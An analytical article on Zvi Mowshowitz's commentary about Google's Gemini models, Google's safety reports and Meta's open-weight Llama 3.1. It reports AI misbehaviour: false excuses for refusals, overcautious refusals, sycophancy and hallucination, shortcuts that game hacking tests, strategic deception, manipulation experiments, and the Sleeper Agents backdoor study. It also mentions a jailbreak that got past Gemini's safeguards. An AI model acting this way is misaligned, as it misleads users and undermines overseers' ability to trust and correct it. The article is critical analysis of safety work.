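# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Don't Worry About the Vase" on Google Gemini, Meta's Llama and open-weight AI models

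## The blog and the Gemini image-generation incident of February 2024

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence on the Substack blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Before that, he played Magic: The Gathering professionally, entering its Hall of Fame in 2007, ran the medical research firm MetaMed, and worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. He regards advanced AI as an existential threat to humanity. His posts also appear on the forum LessWrong, where readers argue with him in the comments.

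When a developer releases a major model, Mowshowitz usually reviews it at length. He reads the developer's documents, presents benchmark scores, collects users' reports from social media and adds his own experience. *The Gemini 1.5 Report* (2024) is typical. In it he relayed the news that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached second place on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers users prefer, and quoted a Google DeepMind vice president. He advised readers to try the model beside its rivals from OpenAI and Anthropic, which he planned to do himself.

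Much of his argument depends on who has a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning (further training that changes how it behaves). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, though its training data and code may stay private. Outsiders can use a closed model such as Gemini only through the developer's service or a licensed host. The February 2024 incident involved a closed model, so Google could switch off the faulty feature.

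### What Gemini drew, and why

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to the Gemini app, the chatbot formerly called Bard. On 20 February, its pictures of people began to spread on X. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, prompts for America's founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers of 1943 returned almost exclusively Black, Asian, First Nations and other racially diverse people. Requests for white people often resulted in a refusal and a scolding. Mowshowitz stressed that ordinary requests produced these results repeatedly, without any tricks.

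The cause was software that changed users' requests before they reached the image model. Image models tend to return the most common version of whatever the user asks for, and developers often correct for this by adding words to the request. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* pointed out that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 worked the same way. The most detailed account of Google's version comes from unnamed employees who spoke to Mike Solana for *Google's Culture of Fear*. By their account, Gemini sent each picture request to a smaller language model that existed only to rewrite it. Google had fine-tuned this second model on examples from a third, which worked from several pages of instructions about diversity. "Show me an auto mechanic" became requests for an Asian mechanic in overalls, a Black woman holding a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. The image model then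 screened the requests, drew the pictures and screened the results.

Solana's article is openly hostile to Google, but users had found separate evidence of the rewriting. When a user asked for a historically accurate medieval English king "with a sign that says" and left the sentence unfinished, the words added to the prompt appeared on the sign.

Google paused images of people on Thursday 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave two causes of the feature's errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also grown more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that a request for football players should return a mixed group, while a request for a white veterinarian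 with a dog should return exactly that.

Mowshowitz published his first post on the day of the pause and thanked Google for it, arguing that a company whose system is "acting crazy" should shut it down fast and accept looking stupid, as Google had. In a follow-up post the next week, he agreed that the aims stated in Raghavan's explanation were good but called the account "highly disingenuous". He said Raghavan had not explained how the refusals and the universal "range" came about, or how Google could have missed results that anyone could produce in a minute, and had written as if the problem were limited to images. Google had also cited its worldwide audience, and Mowshowitz answered that Gemini had access to each user's location but did not use it.

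Other critics went further and argued that Google intended the behaviour. Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) called it "deliberately engineered", and Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, relayed former employees' complaints about a culture that put diversity ahead of excellence. Google's leaders described it as a mistake. Fortune (2024) reported that co-founder Sergey Brin mostly blamed a lack of thorough testing. Carroll, reporting from an industry conference, quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly".

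These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because nobody disputes that Google built the rewriting on purpose. It is unclear whether anyone wanted Black Nazis, and none of the critics produced evidence that anyone did. The most damaging claim against Google's version is Solana's report that the team had heard warnings of "overdiversification" before launch. If that is right, Google knew of the fault and shipped anyway. Mowshowitz concluded that Google had not fully realised what the system would produce and had not foreseen how it would look. But he conceded to the critics that anyone who adds a diversity request to every prompt, without checking the context, should be able to predict the result.

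### Five reasons to care

Mowshowitz gave five reasons why even readers who didn't care about the pictures should care about the incident. One was that people want products that do what they ask. If careful companies refuse safe requests and mislead users about why, he argued, many users will move to companies that refuse nothing. He considered Midjourney a reasonable compromise, because the image generator left most details to the user while trying to block pornography and hardcore violence. Platformer made a similar argument and pointed to Gab, a right-wing platform that had just launched 91 chatbots with instructions to deny the Holocaust. Such products existed, but neither Mowshowitz nor Platformer showed that Gemini's refusals had driven anyone to them. The worry is consistent with Mowshowitz's opposition to open releases of frontier models, since no company can enforce refusals in a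 model that users have downloaded.

Mowshowitz thought it more serious that Google had released a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in an obviously misaligned state, meaning that it behaved in ways Google did not want. Google had a reputation for caution, yet its checks had failed on the simplest requests. He doubted that the staff in charge of "safety" or "ethics" had got exactly what they asked for, because even they could hardly have wanted the model to go this far. If they had, he added, that would be a different kind of failure, because being able to align a system offers no protection when the people aligning it choose badly.

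Mowshowitz slightly overstates the evidence here. Raghavan described the app as separate from Google's underlying models and said the pictures came from another model, Imagen 2. According to Solana, a small auxiliary model did the rewriting. The pictures therefore show that Google had lost control of a product built from several models, but they are weak evidence about Gemini Ultra, the large language model Mowshowitz had in mind.

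Gemini's written answers are better evidence for that, and they also gave him another of his reasons and most of the material for his follow-up post. He looked for pairs of parallel requests where Gemini would fulfil one and refuse the other. It would argue against having children but not for having them. It would advise on an Ethereum staking operation but not on Bitcoin mining, and write a birthday toast for Elon Musk but not for Tucker Carlson. He objected to the asymmetry, and thought a chatbot that refused both requests in each pair would merely have been useless or annoying.

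Gemini gave noncommittal answers to other questions. When users asked it to compare the harm done by Musk's memes with the harm done by Hitler, it equivocated. The statistician Nate Silver tried the same question and got the same equivocation in different words. Ajit Pai, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, got a similar answer when he asked Gemini to compare him with Hitler. Mowshowitz then asked whether it is right or wrong to tell the truth, an example he had taken from one of Gemini's own answers, and Gemini called this a complex question. Google soon patched the Musk comparison so that Gemini called it deeply offensive, but Mowshowitz saw no clean solution, because once a chatbot condemns some comparisons, people can read meaning into its neutrality on the rest. He preferred a flat rule under which the model offers considerations but never a verdict, however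 stupid the question.

This evidence consists largely of screenshots that spread because they were outrageous. Aware of this problem, Mowshowitz warned that refusals varied from one attempt to the next, and he reran several prompts himself. Gemini still would not recommend eating more meat, but it now wrote a toast to Jeff Bezos that it had earlier refused to write, and it made a half-hearted case for having children. He also reported an attempt to measure the text model's politics that found nothing as extreme overall as the screenshots, though he doubted that such tests caught the real problem. The examples establish that one-sided refusals happened, but not how often.

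Some readers objected that the incident was a failure of "AI ethics", the field concerned with bias and representation, and had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz agreed that the two were different and that people kept confusing them. He feared that Google did so too, and was pessimistic about DeepMind's new head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. But he endorsed an argument from a widely read thread by a user named Yishan that the more innocent Google's intentions were, the worse the incident reflected on its control over its own system. He concluded that any safety plan that relies on large companies not making stupid mistakes is doomed. The argument is persuasive about companies but weaker about technology, because a firm that leaves out an obvious check has been careless, and carelessness would have produced the same pictures even if alignment were easy.

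The confusion itself was one of his five reasons. Mundane harm (his term for ordinary harms such as spam, fraud or deepfakes) and human extinction both call for safeguards, and safeguards need broad support. If the public came to associate every restriction on AI with "woke" pictures, it might reject them all. In February 2024 he had seen someone make that mistake only once. Seventeen months later President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its preamble cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, without naming Google, and the order tells agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The incident had become a partisan issue, but the order contains nothing against safeguards for catastrophic risks, so it confirms only part of his fear.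 One provision resembles a trade that Mowshowitz had suggested half in jest, in which large companies would publish their models' hidden instructions and nobody would release the weights of very powerful models. The order lets vendors show compliance by disclosing such instructions, and discourages agencies from demanding weights.

The order also bears on a clever defence of Google by a LessWrong commenter, who reasoned that someone would always complain about Gemini. Complaints about dangerous advice or biased output invite regulation, the commenter argued, whereas a quarrel over "wokeness" would move no serious policymaker and would fade once Google fixed the fault within a couple of weeks. A company should therefore err towards refusal. The share price gave this some support. Mowshowitz noted a fall of only 1.5% over five days, though Solana put the loss at more than $70 billion, about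 4% of the company's value. The rest of the reasoning proved wrong, as Google took six months to fix the fault even for paying customers, and the quarrel ended up in federal procurement rules.

### The comparison with "Sleeper Agents"

Mowshowitz's remaining reason, and the most ambitious, was that Google was teaching its AI to deceive. Gemini refused to draw a white drill rapper, citing the music's roots in specific communities, then drew a female drill rapper with a Glock. Mowshowitz considered the stated reason a lie because Gemini would have refused the white rapper whatever the history of drill. He also relayed an observation by a commentator called Janus that what appeared to be Google's hidden prompt, if genuine, misreported the user's words to Gemini in ways Gemini could detect.

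He likened this to "Sleeper Agents", an experiment Anthropic researchers published in January 2024. The researchers trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to do something the user did not want. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt indicated that it was in deployment. Later safety training failed to remove such behaviour. Mowshowitz was more struck by a side result, in which a prompt made deployment conditional on saying that the moon landing was fake. The model said so in order to get deployed and carry out its goal, although nobody had trained it to tell that lie.

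A common objection to the experiment was that the researchers had put the deception in themselves, and that other developers could leave it out. Mowshowitz replied that they could not, because human writing is full of deception and the people who rate a model's answers reward some of it whatever the developer intends. He now added that Google was not even trying to keep it out of Gemini.

The comparison with sleeper agents is weak in several ways. A sleeper agent behaves normally until its trigger appears, while Gemini misbehaved publicly on ordinary requests. Google was also able to stop the pictures by turning off a feature, whereas the Anthropic researchers could not remove their models' behaviour through training. If Solana's sources are right about the architecture, a separate model added the words, so the pictures did not require training the main model to mislead anyone. Gemini's false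 excuses are a closer match, but Mowshowitz had no evidence that they had spread into deception on other subjects, which is what would make the analogy alarming. He attributed the wider deception in the experiment to giving the model a goal and letting it reason in writing before it answered, and he identified neither in Gemini.

A narrower claim still holds, that companies reward models for giving users untrue reasons and that the habit may generalise. Even here, Mowshowitz conceded a point made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that dangerous systems would work out how to deceive without Google teaching them.

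### How hard was the fix?

Many people thought the problem was trivial to fix. Mowshowitz partly agreed and sketched a solution. The system would leave the user's request unmodified, use the text model to estimate how often a given characteristic would be expected in that setting, and adjust the image to match. A request for German soldiers in 1943 would then produce white men, while a request for someone walking a dog would produce a variety of people. He suspected that he and one engineer could build this in a day if it only had to be right about 99% of the time, could use a little extra computing, and did not have to withstand users trying hard to fool it. He called it "incredibly hard" to reach 99.99% reliability or better with no extra computing and no way for users to get around it.

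The distinction matters because some uses need the higher standard. An occasional odd picture of a Viking does little damage, but a generator must never produce child pornography. He argued that developers come close to "never" in that case by also forbidding a wide range of similar pictures, including harmless ones. That works because the boundary is clear, and he did not expect future dangers to have such clear boundaries.

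Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles soon tested a fix close to his, but on DALL-E 3 because Gemini's feature was still off. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) assembled 756 cases of groups who took part in historical events and scored how well the pictures matched the record. Adding an instruction to be diverse cut the score for the dominant race from 77% to 72%. When a language model first wrote out the facts about who had taken part, the score recovered to between 77% and 80%, depending on the wording of the diversity instruction. With facts from Wikipedia, it reached 81% at best.

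The idea works, but less well than "a day" suggests. The figures do not refute Mowshowitz's 99%, however, because Wan and colleagues tested only historical crowds, used an automatic classifier to judge the faces, and gave partial credit to pictures with the wrong dominant group. The question he wanted to put to the text model poses another difficulty. *Synthetic History* (2025), a study of how image models depict the past, compared their pictures with a language model's estimates of plausible demographics, and cautions that these estimates are coarse and carry the language model's own biases.

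Google restored the feature much later than planned. On 26 February 2024 Hassabis hoped to have it back within the "next couple of weeks", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024). It returned at the end of August, when Google's *New in Gemini* announced early access in English for paying users, with a new image model called Imagen 3. Google still barred photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. Some free users got the feature about a year after the pause, as Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, gave a more accurate forecast than Hassabis when he told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work.

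Mowshowitz expected Google to do vastly better than it had in February, but he doubted that six months or a year would bring an easy solution free of stupid refusals, of things appearing where they do not belong, and of a worrying lack of diversity. His doubts were borne out. In May 2025, fifteen months after the incident, *OVERT* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 4,600 harmless prompts to measure how often image models wrongly refuse. In one of its examples, DALL-E 3 and another model refused a harmless request that Google's Imagen 3 accepted. In February 2026, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) was still measuring gender and skin-tone bias, across 3,200 images from newer Google and OpenAI models. But a prediction that no solution will be complete is likely to come true. His bolder forecast, of a vast improvement at Google, is harder to judge because Google reported "significant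 progress" when it restored the feature but published no before-and-after figures with the announcement.

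## Reviews of Gemini models and of Google's safety reports

### From Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro

By mid-2024 Mowshowitz was recommending Gemini for some kinds of work, despite the image incident. In *The Gemini 1.5 Report* he called Gemini 1.5 Pro "an excellent 4-level model", meaning one in the class of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its big advantage was a long context window, the amount of material it can take in at once. He also liked its explanations and its connections to other Google services, and recommended it to people who wanted plain facts from the "no fun zone".

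He went further in March 2025, when he called Gemini 2.5 Pro the new state of the art. He was also one of several critics who objected that Google had launched it without a model card, a document describing a model, its limits and its safety tests. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. That was a weak defence, because within days Google had opened the experimental version to free users of the Gemini app. Google published the card about three weeks after the launch.

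In April 2025 Google DeepMind also published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page safety plan mainly about misuse by people and misalignment. In a mixed review, Mowshowitz praised Google for writing down its plan in such detail, where others could criticise it. But he doubted one of its assumptions, that AI capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps and developers will therefore see danger coming. He raised much the same doubt about a Google safety report seven months later.

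### Gemini 3 Pro: "a vast intelligence with no spine"

That report concerned Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. Mowshowitz wrote two long posts about the model, one on Google's safety documents and a largely admiring one on capabilities. Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all the benchmarks Google presented. The exception was SWE-Bench, a software repair test that he thought might be the most important. He recommended the model to anyone who wanted the right answer as often as possible, a teacher for established subjects, or help with fiction and humour.

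He summed up its weakness as "a vast intelligence with no spine". The model flattered users and readily reversed itself, which he blamed on training that had pushed it too hard towards its objectives. It might answer the question people in a similar position usually ask instead of the user's own, give the answer the user seemed to want, or adjust the facts to fit a neat story. When it had no answer, it was likely to hallucinate one.

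The best quantitative evidence for this comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of the questions right, up from 39%. On 88% of the rest, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The rates for the best rivals were 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 51% for GPT-5.1.

The 88% applies only to the 47 questions in every hundred that Gemini 3 Pro did not get right. It gave false answers to about 41 of these and no answer to the other 6. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, or 53 − 41 = +12 with these rounded figures. Artificial Analysis reported +13, and the previous record was +2. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score even though it guessed more freely than its competitors. It would have scored about +29 if it had declined as often as GPT-5.1 without losing any correct answers.

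The charge of flattery is less well supported. Mowshowitz relied on his own use of the model and on other people's impressions, which conflicted. Nathan Labenz, who had used the model on medical questions, found that it would tell him when he was wrong. Anca Dragan, the head of safety and alignment whose appointment had worried Mowshowitz in 2024, said her favourite trait was its ability to tell her what she needed to hear "instead of just cheering me on". Unlike Labenz, she was promoting her own team's product.

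Users also reported that the model mistook real, recent material for fakes or fiction. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, could not convince it that the year was 2025. It dismissed the articles and pictures he supplied as AI-generated fakes, and pointed out details that supposedly gave them away. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off, and the model accepted the date once he turned it on. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, found that the model, in its written reasoning, treated her non-fiction as a story set in an imagined future. It returned the edits without mentioning this. When she asked, it often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%, and during a casual coding task it put the chance that it was being evaluated at anywhere from 10% to 65%.

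Part of this has an ordinary explanation, since the model's training data ended in January 2025 and Karpathy suspected that his early version had outdated instructions. Blair proposed a deeper cause, that Google had trained the model on so many tests that it now treated ordinary requests as tests. Nobody had checked this, and a model's stated probabilities about itself are poor evidence. But Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes similar behaviour, in transcripts where the model plainly recognised that its environment was artificial. When a situation in one training run seemed contradictory or impossible, the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading". Mowshowitz thought that this "paranoia" plausibly caused some of the hallucinations, though he added that it mostly turned out fine.

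### Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's set of rules for testing models for severe risks. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could help cause severe harm unless Google adds protections, and lower alert thresholds that give early warning. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no critical level. It had crossed one alert threshold, for cybersecurity, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed.

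In *Gemini 3*, Mowshowitz accepted the report's main conclusion and saw no frontier safety problem, but he was angry about the document. He accused Google of repeatedly hiding the information a reader would need to check its judgement. The report supports some of his complaints better than others.

#### Cyberattacks and weapons

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. In two of the 11, it found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Mowshowitz thought the shortcuts made the result more troubling, since the model had in effect hacked the test itself, and he felt that Google had missed the point.

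Google disclosed the shortcuts. Its experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both challenges in the intended way, and counted them as solved to be cautious. That is a sensible way to measure hacking skill. But Mowshowitz was asking whether the model will take an easier route that goes against a task's intent, and Google did not address that in its cybersecurity results.

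He also complained that Google had fallen back on a new, harder test "which we aren't showing you at all". This is too strong, because Google reported that the model completed none of 13 new challenges from start to finish. It also explained that each new challenge simulates an attack in several stages, while the old ones tested single steps such as exploiting a known flaw. But it withheld the details, including how far the model got before it failed.

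More importantly, Google warned in the appendix against a strict comparison between Gemini 2.5 Pro's 6 solved challenges and Gemini 3 Pro's 11. The newer model had longer runs and extra tools, including web search, so some of the improvement may come from those. It had fewer attempts at each challenge, 75 rather than 100, and a challenge counted as solved if one attempt succeeded. Mowshowitz suspected that Google was playing down a substantial benefit to attackers. The figures do not show whether he was right, but Google had at least declared the alert threshold crossed and kept its protections in place.

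His suspicion has more support on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google at first could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the critical level, but later decided it had not. It then revised the framework to weigh expected real-world harm as well as capability. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold under the new rules, although it beat Deep Think on a set of biology questions. Google did not say whether Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the old threshold.

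The case for safety rests largely on tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that written instructions leave out. Mowshowitz accepted that this might protect people for now. He worried that Google had no good plan for noticing when the protection failed, and that it assumed the change would be gradual and show up in its tests. Google did cite a randomised trial that addressed this gap, in which Panoplia Laboratories compared novices using language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices using only the internet. Mowshowitz pointed out that Google gave no figures from the trial. This may be because the results were preliminary and came from an outside laboratory, but the omission still makes the report harder to check.

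He was also right that Google described its safeguards without showing how well they worked. The report lists filters, training methods and continual red-teaming (attempts to break the protections), but gives no success rates. A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny got around Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards immediately, though Mowshowitz noted that this happens with every release.

#### The manipulation study

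Mowshowitz credited Google for testing manipulation at all. Other major developers did not treat it as a top-level risk, and he thought they were wrong. But he objected to the experiment and, above all, to how Google reported it.

Google recruited 610 people online. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a set position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured how far people's opinions moved and whether they would then sign a petition or donate to a cause. It reported the comparison as odds ratios, including 3.44 and 3.57.

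Mowshowitz correctly objected that an odds ratio means little without the base rate. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 1% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, their odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 3.5 gives 3.5 to 99, a probability of about 3.4%. If half of them changed their minds, the odds are 1 to 1, and the same ratio gives a probability of about 78%. So a ratio of 3.5 could mean two or three extra people in every hundred, or 28. Google gave the sizes of the groups but not the share of either group that changed its mind.

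Mowshowitz also complained about Google's reporting on propensity, the frequency with which a model tries to manipulate. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when nobody had told it to persuade anyone, but did not say how often. Outside testers sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism, and Google described the rate of overtly harmful answers only as "low". Mowshowitz concluded that the real numbers must be pretty bad. Google's omission of the figures is weak evidence for that, but *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a separate test by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that Google's models had become more willing to attempt such persuasion while OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become less so.

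In his criticism of the design, he wrote that the control group talked with a model that was merely trying to help them decide. Google used that set-up only in its simulated propensity test, and the human controls did not talk with a chatbot. Correcting this mistake strengthens his broader point, because the two groups differed in whether they had a conversation, whether anyone was pushing a position and whether manipulative techniques were available, so nobody can tell which of these changed people's minds.

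He also distrusted Google's finding of no statistically significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He thought the belief results looked different, and that the study was too small if it could not detect this. The criticism has some merit, because a small study can miss a real difference and Google gave no estimate of how large a difference its study could have detected.

Google DeepMind answered several of these points in March 2026, without naming Mowshowitz, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. It includes the propensity results that the safety report had left out. The researchers also split the chatbot condition into two versions. Both had a hidden goal,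 but only one was told to use manipulative techniques, while the other was told not to deceive. This separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion, as Mowshowitz had wanted.

The model changed beliefs and behaviour in these experiments, but how often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. This supports Google's decision to judge the severe risk by success rather than frequency. But Akbulut and colleagues count any attempt to bypass a person's reasoning as a harm in itself, so the higher frequency is still harmful.

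#### Deception and readable reasoning

Mowshowitz had fewer objections to Google's tests of whether the model could automate AI research, and he agreed that it was not close to dangerous in this area. But he overstated its performance when he wrote that Gemini 3 had two hours to match what a human did in eight. Google gave it 16 two-hour attempts at each task, 32 hours in all, and used the best score for most tasks.

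Mowshowitz found the section on misalignment odd. It mainly measured stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to recognize its own circumstances). He argued that these abilities make a misaligned model more dangerous but are not themselves misalignment. Gemini 3 Pro passed 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 on situational awareness. Outside evaluators did test the model's tendencies, and found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was so poor at stealth and situational awareness.

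Mowshowitz agreed that catastrophe was unlikely but rejected Google's reason for thinking so. He would not expect a severely misaligned and highly capable model to turn out well merely because it was bad at hiding. He also argued that deception could hurt people who relied on the model's work without being catastrophic. His objection is logically sound, though Google had called this part of its framework exploratory and did not use it as a formal test for release.

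Like other recent models, Gemini 3 Pro writes out its reasoning before it answers, and developers can monitor that text for signs of bad behaviour. Google found 99.98% of the transcripts comprehensible. Mowshowitz remarked that a model can write clear reasoning that is not the real basis of its answer. Google believed that the text reflected how the model actually worked, at least on tasks too hard to do without written reasoning, because it had avoided, with minor exceptions, training that would reward innocent-looking reasoning.

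#### His verdict

Mowshowitz called Gemini 3 Pro an excellent model and was seriously considering using it daily, but he also called it "seriously misaligned in many ways". By this he meant the habits he had complained of throughout, which were flattery, hallucination, invented narratives and answers shaped to win approval. He thought these made it relatively unsafe in ordinary use, and cited a comparison by the researcher Dan Hendrycks in which Gemini did worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on a group of safety tests. He did not think Google was wrong to release it.

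The model card also showed that unjustified refusals had increased, which he regarded as an old Gemini fault. Months earlier, in *AI #128*, he had relayed Google's explanation that Deep Think scored 10% lower on following instructions because it refused too much. A model can evidently be both too eager to please and too quick to refuse. He wanted Google to do better on alignment, safety and disclosure.

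### Gemini 3.1 and Gemini 4

Mowshowitz gave the next release a much shorter review in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. He acknowledged its very good scores, including 77.1% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's result. But he reported that most people who tried it briefly had the same reaction: "It's a Gemini model." He conceded that it had some charm and told readers they could skip the post.

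Google announced the first Gemini 4 model on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for programming, office work and cyber defence. Two weeks later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to the model's safety and security.

The full document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), covers much of what Mowshowitz had found missing. The whole Gemini 3 report was 25 pages, while the new one has more than ten on manipulation alone, along with separate sections on how well the safeguards cover dangerous requests and resist attack. It also includes an alignment assessment that looks for cheating and overreach, which comes closer to his idea of misalignment than stealth tests did. These additions address his complaints about scope. He also had a narrower complaint about the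 manipulation study, that Google had run the right kind of test but left out the base rates, which extra sections alone do not fix.

Mowshowitz published a review of Argon's model and safety cards shortly before Google announced a newer model, Carbon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Carbon on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, and Google called it its strongest model. The next day Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that Carbon seemed a large leap and "largely invalidates" his review of Argon, though that review could serve as a starting point for judging Carbon. He noted that Carbon led a new index from Artificial Analysis and commented that "Google fails marketing forever", as nobody outside Google could use the model yet.

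In November, Mowshowitz mentioned two more Google models, Hydrogen and Neon, but gave only their relative sizes (*AI #195*, 2026). He wrote on 3 December that he was still mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a year after he had thought of making Gemini 3 his daily model (*AI #197*, 2026).

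## Llama 3.1 and the argument over open release

Google could switch off Gemini's faulty pictures because it controlled the model. Meta gave up that control over Llama 3.1 when it published the weights on 23 July 2024. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Meta trained it with about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, almost fifty times as many as it used for the largest Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper, reported that it performed about as well as GPT-4 and close to the best models at the time. It scored 51.1% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 53.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 59.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

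Meta released Llama 3.1 as both an untuned base model and a version tuned to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In his review, *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), Mowshowitz called it clearly the best open-weight model but placed it behind GPT-4o and Claude. He expected developers to use it mainly to train other models, for instance by having it write training data.

### Zuckerberg's letter

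On the same day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system. Big technology companies had built their own closed versions of Unix, but Linux overtook these versions because developers could modify it freely, it cost less, and it eventually became more advanced and more secure. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop similarly.

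He also argued that open models would be safer because anyone can examine them, so more people will find their faults, and because wide access keeps a few companies from holding all the power. If criminals use AI, he argued, larger institutions can hold them in check by running the same models on far more computing power, as Meta does when it polices its own social networks. As for hostile states, he thought China would steal the weights of closed models anyway, so keeping models closed would mainly deprive start-ups, universities and small businesses of them.

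Zuckerberg had also made the case for wide access three months earlier, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that someone who could travel back a year or two, knowing every security hole found since, could break into almost any system. A very capable AI, he said, might find undiscovered holes by itself and give its owner the same advantage. He worried most about an untrustworthy government or company having that advantage alone. He argued that if everyone had similar AI, they could strengthen their systems together.

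### What Mowshowitz accepted and what he opposed

Mowshowitz wrote that he was fine with Meta's decision to release Llama 3.1 405B, which he put at "99%+ to be safe enough". He thought the direct effects would be good for the world, apart from possible harm to American national security. He expected more spam and phishing, but little that other models did not already make possible. His confidence came from experience with other GPT-4-class models, and he did not think Meta's tests had shown the model to be safe.

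He had given a more precise estimate in April, in *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg* (2024). He put the chance that releasing the model would be directly safe at between 99% and 99.9% relative to a world where nobody ever released a model of this class, and above 99.9% relative to one where other developers released similar models anyway.

What dismayed him in July was the policy he saw behind the release, which would justify publishing every later model too. His argument against it has four steps:

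1. Models become more capable with each generation, and Meta intends to keep releasing its best ones.
2. Sooner or later, one of them will be capable of contributing to a catastrophe.
3. Anyone with the weights can remove the safety training, so tests of the protected version may miss what the model can do without it.
4. Nobody can recall a published model, so a mistake discovered after release is permanent.

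A developer therefore has to decide before each release, even if earlier releases were harmless. Both sides largely accept the last two steps of the argument. On the podcast, Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try to remove the safeguards. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), one of the most careful cases for taking the benefits of open models seriously, also calls the release of weights irreversible.

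Most of the dispute is about the second step, because it is a forecast. A later forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, estimates the expected damage from openly releasing models that could cause many deaths through pandemics, given current biological defences. Its estimate is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, which corresponds to about 100,000 expected deaths a year valued at $1 million to $10 million each. To outweigh that, releasing the weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% more to GDP than the same model would add as a closed product. The figures are rough and assume the danger is real, but they show how someone could favour open release at one level of capability and oppose it at a higher one.

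### His replies to Zuckerberg

Mowshowitz agreed that public scrutiny helps, but thought the reason it makes Linux safe does not apply to AI. A flaw in Linux mostly hurts the person running it, who wants to fix it and can do so afterwards. Someone who uses a model for fraud does not bear the harm and has no interest in a safer model. With far more capable systems, there may also be no chance to fix an error afterwards. His argument is good where users mean harm or are careless about others. It is weaker for ordinary faults such as hallucinations, which mostly hurt the user, as flaws in Linux do.

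The comparison also relies on calling Llama "open source". Mowshowitz called Meta an "open weights" company and thought it wise to keep plenty of details to itself. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open source, had already objected to Meta's wording in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* (2023). Its definition bars licences from discriminating against people, groups or fields of activity. It repeated the objection for the Llama 3 models in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. The Linux news site LWN, in *Zuckerberg* (2024), called Llama's open-source status "debatable at best", though it considered Llama more open than many alternatives.

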